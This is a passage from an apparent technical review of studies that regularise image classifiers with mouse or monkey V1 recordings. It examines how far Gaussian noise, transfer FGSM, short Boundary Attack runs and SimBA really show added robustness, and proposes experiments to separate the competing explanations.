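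The regulariser's effect also depends on which animal's recordings it uses. When spatial frequency is scaled to the size of the pictures, neurons in mouse V1 prefer about 2.7 cycles per image and those in monkey V1 about 16. A network regularised with monkey recordings showed a much weaker shift towards low frequencies, and its average smallest perturbation rose only from 1.93 to 2.64 levels. Li and colleagues suspect that monkey V1 also encodes robust features that aren't low-frequency.

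Low frequencies can't be the whole explanation. Too much blur makes a network less accurate on corrupted images, and on ImageNet the robust networks followed the pattern of the blurred ones less closely than on CIFAR-10. Findings from other studies also conflict on what makes a representation brain-like. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* found that two robust networks spread their activity over slightly fewer dimensions than non-robust ones. *On 1/n neural representation and robustness* (Nassar, Sokol and colleagues, 2020) used a penalty that makes the variance along the nth dimension shrink as 1/n, as in mouse V1. The penalty made MNIST networks more robust to white-box FGSM and PGD, but these networks spread their activity over many more dimensions than an ordinary network does.

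### How independent are the three successes?

Gaussian noise, transfer FGSM and the Boundary Attack overlap considerably as Attias and colleagues ran them, so they are not three fully separate pieces of evidence.

Most of the paper's Boundary Attack scores come from 50-step runs in Foolbox, a software library of attacks that runs 25,000 steps by default. Unless the user chooses another starting point, Foolbox blends the original image with uniform random noise until the network mislabels it, so the distance at the start of the attack already measures robustness to noise. The paper doesn't name the version of Foolbox, but an older release has the same defaults.

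Fifty steps can't improve much on this start. The inward step is initially 1% of the distance, and at that size even 50 successful steps would shorten the perturbation by only 40%. Foolbox adjusts the step size during the run, but it updates its success statistics only every ten steps.

Most of the Boundary Attack's steps would also fail. Suppose the noise first fools an ordinary network at an L2 size of 1.6, as large as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05, while the nearest boundary point is 0.09 from the original image. If the boundary is flat, a 1% step toward the image after a 1% sideways step succeeds only about 4% of the time. About two of 50 steps would succeed, leaving the attack 1.57 from the image, more than 17 times as far as the nearest boundary point. Real boundaries curve, so the exact figure will differ, but the attack's slow start in the HopSkipJump paper's CIFAR-10 tests fits this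 pattern.

Regularising with raw pixel similarity gave modest gains on Gaussian noise and on the short Boundary Attack, but no consistent gain on transfer FGSM. This fits the reading that the Boundary Attack score mostly measures tolerance of noise, in which case a regulariser that improves noise tolerance should also improve that score.

The transfer test favours the regularised networks in a different way, because the substitute network used to compute its perturbations was an ordinary one. The frequency results suggest that an ordinary network is most sensitive to very fine patterns, so its gradient puts much of the perturbation into those patterns, and a network that relies on broader patterns will be less affected by it.

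Of the four tests, only SimBA had enough opportunity to adapt its perturbations to the regularised network. Gaussian noise involves no search, transfer FGSM computed its perturbations on another model, and the Boundary Attack had barely begun its search.

The gains may still be real. The white-box attacks in the two mouse studies did search the regularised networks, and they showed that the boundary had moved. For the pixel-based version, the 10,000-step runs could be better evidence than the 50-step scores if their median distances also increased.

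### Why might SimBA still succeed?

SimBA can add or subtract either single pixels or cosine waves, and the explanation depends on which it used. Attias and colleagues don't state this, the step size or the query budget. Foolbox's list of attacks doesn't include SimBA, so we can't infer these settings from its defaults. The explanations below are hypotheses, and no published experiment distinguishes between them.

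**The gain may be too small for SimBA to detect.** For the linear classifier that spreads its weight evenly over 1,024 pixels, pixel-based SimBA with a step of 0.2 needs about 14 accepted steps to cross a boundary at the mouse study's distance of 0.09, and 21 at 0.13. These take roughly 22 and 31 queries. The perturbation's L2 size grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so a 44% increase in distance raises it by just 20%, from 0.76 to 0.91. If the attack could make several hundred queries, it would fool both networks on almost every image, and their success rates would look the same.

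**The penalty may not protect against sparse changes.** In the pixel basis, each SimBA step changes one pixel by 51 brightness levels at the usual step size. The penalty is based on the similarity between whole images, which one changed pixel hardly affects. Training therefore does little to directly reduce the network's sensitivity to a single changed pixel.

Two results count against this. Networks trained with raw pixel similarity did better under heavy salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. Networks trained with the thresholded version did better on a group of corruptions that includes a similar kind of noise. But changing random pixels is a weaker test than changing pixels an attacker has chosen.

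Li and colleagues (2019) tested chosen sparse changes with white-box attacks, but they report the result inconsistently. In the text of their supplement, they write that attacks measured by L0, the number of changed pixels, worked equally well on all networks. The chart caption instead lists L0 among the measures on which the mouse penalty increased robustness, and it omits L2, for which the text reports a gain. The text is more likely to be right, because Li and colleagues take the equal L0 results as a sign that the other gains don't come from gradient masking. If the text is right, the mouse penalty gives no protection against sparse changes, and the sparse explanation becomes more plausible.

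**SimBA may have used the low frequencies that the networks rely on.** This explanation applies only if the attack used the cosine basis. If it starts with the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction, its first waves complete fewer than two cycles across a 32 by 32 image. A blur of 1.5 pixels would keep more than 80% of such a wave's L2 norm but only 19% of the L2 norm of Gaussian noise. A network that behaves as if it blurred its input would therefore resist noise but still be vulnerable to these waves.

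The same calculation makes low frequencies a poor explanation if SimBA changed single pixels. A single changed pixel contains all frequencies equally, like white noise, so the blur would also reduce it to 19%. A network that resists noise for this reason should resist single-pixel steps too. The sparse explanation therefore depends on Attias and colleagues having used the pixel basis, while the low-frequency explanation depends on their having used a different one.

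**Confidence scores may help the attacker get around the penalty.** SimBA can combine many small drops in confidence, even if none would change the label on its own. The penalty might make the network tolerate larger random changes without making this gradual search harder. It could even make the search easier if the scores change more smoothly and the result of each small step better predicts the result of the next.

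The attacker's access to scores can't explain the failure by itself, though. NATTACK, which also uses scores, needed much larger perturbations on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network tested by Dong and colleagues than on an ordinary one. An attacker with scores still has to reach the decision boundary, so a large enough increase in the distance to it affects the results.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

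The most direct experiment is to run SimBA on the same networks in several bases, with the same step size and query limits, and plot success against queries and perturbation size. One basis should contain only high-frequency waves, which spread over the whole image but avoid the broad patterns.

Foolbox also includes PointwiseAttack, which starts from a mislabelled image and moves it back towards the original one pixel value at a time. It needs only labels, so it can separate the effect of sparse changes from the effect of scores. The table shows whether each explanation, taken alone, predicts that the regularised networks will do better than ordinary ones:

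| Experiment | Sparse changes | Low frequencies | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA with single pixels | No gain | Gain | No gain |
| SimBA with low-frequency waves | Gain | No gain | No gain |
| SimBA with high-frequency waves | Gain | Gain | No gain |
| PointwiseAttack | No gain | Gain | Gain |
| Boundary Attack, run to convergence | Gain | Gain | Gain |

If the converged Boundary Attack shows little or no gain, the simplest explanation is that the pixel-based penalty hardly moved the boundary and the 50-step scores mostly reflected noise. HopSkipJump would give the same information with fewer queries. A white-box attack of the kind used in the mouse studies would measure the distance to the boundary more reliably than either, and Foolbox has versions of it for the L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity norms. Rerunning the L0 version on the mouse-regularised networks would also settle the contradiction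 in the 2019 supplement.

A transfer FGSM test should use both ordinary and regularised substitutes to attack each kind of network, with the substitutes trained from different random starts than the targets. If the regularised network keeps its advantage only against ordinary substitutes, the gain comes from the mismatch between substitute and target.
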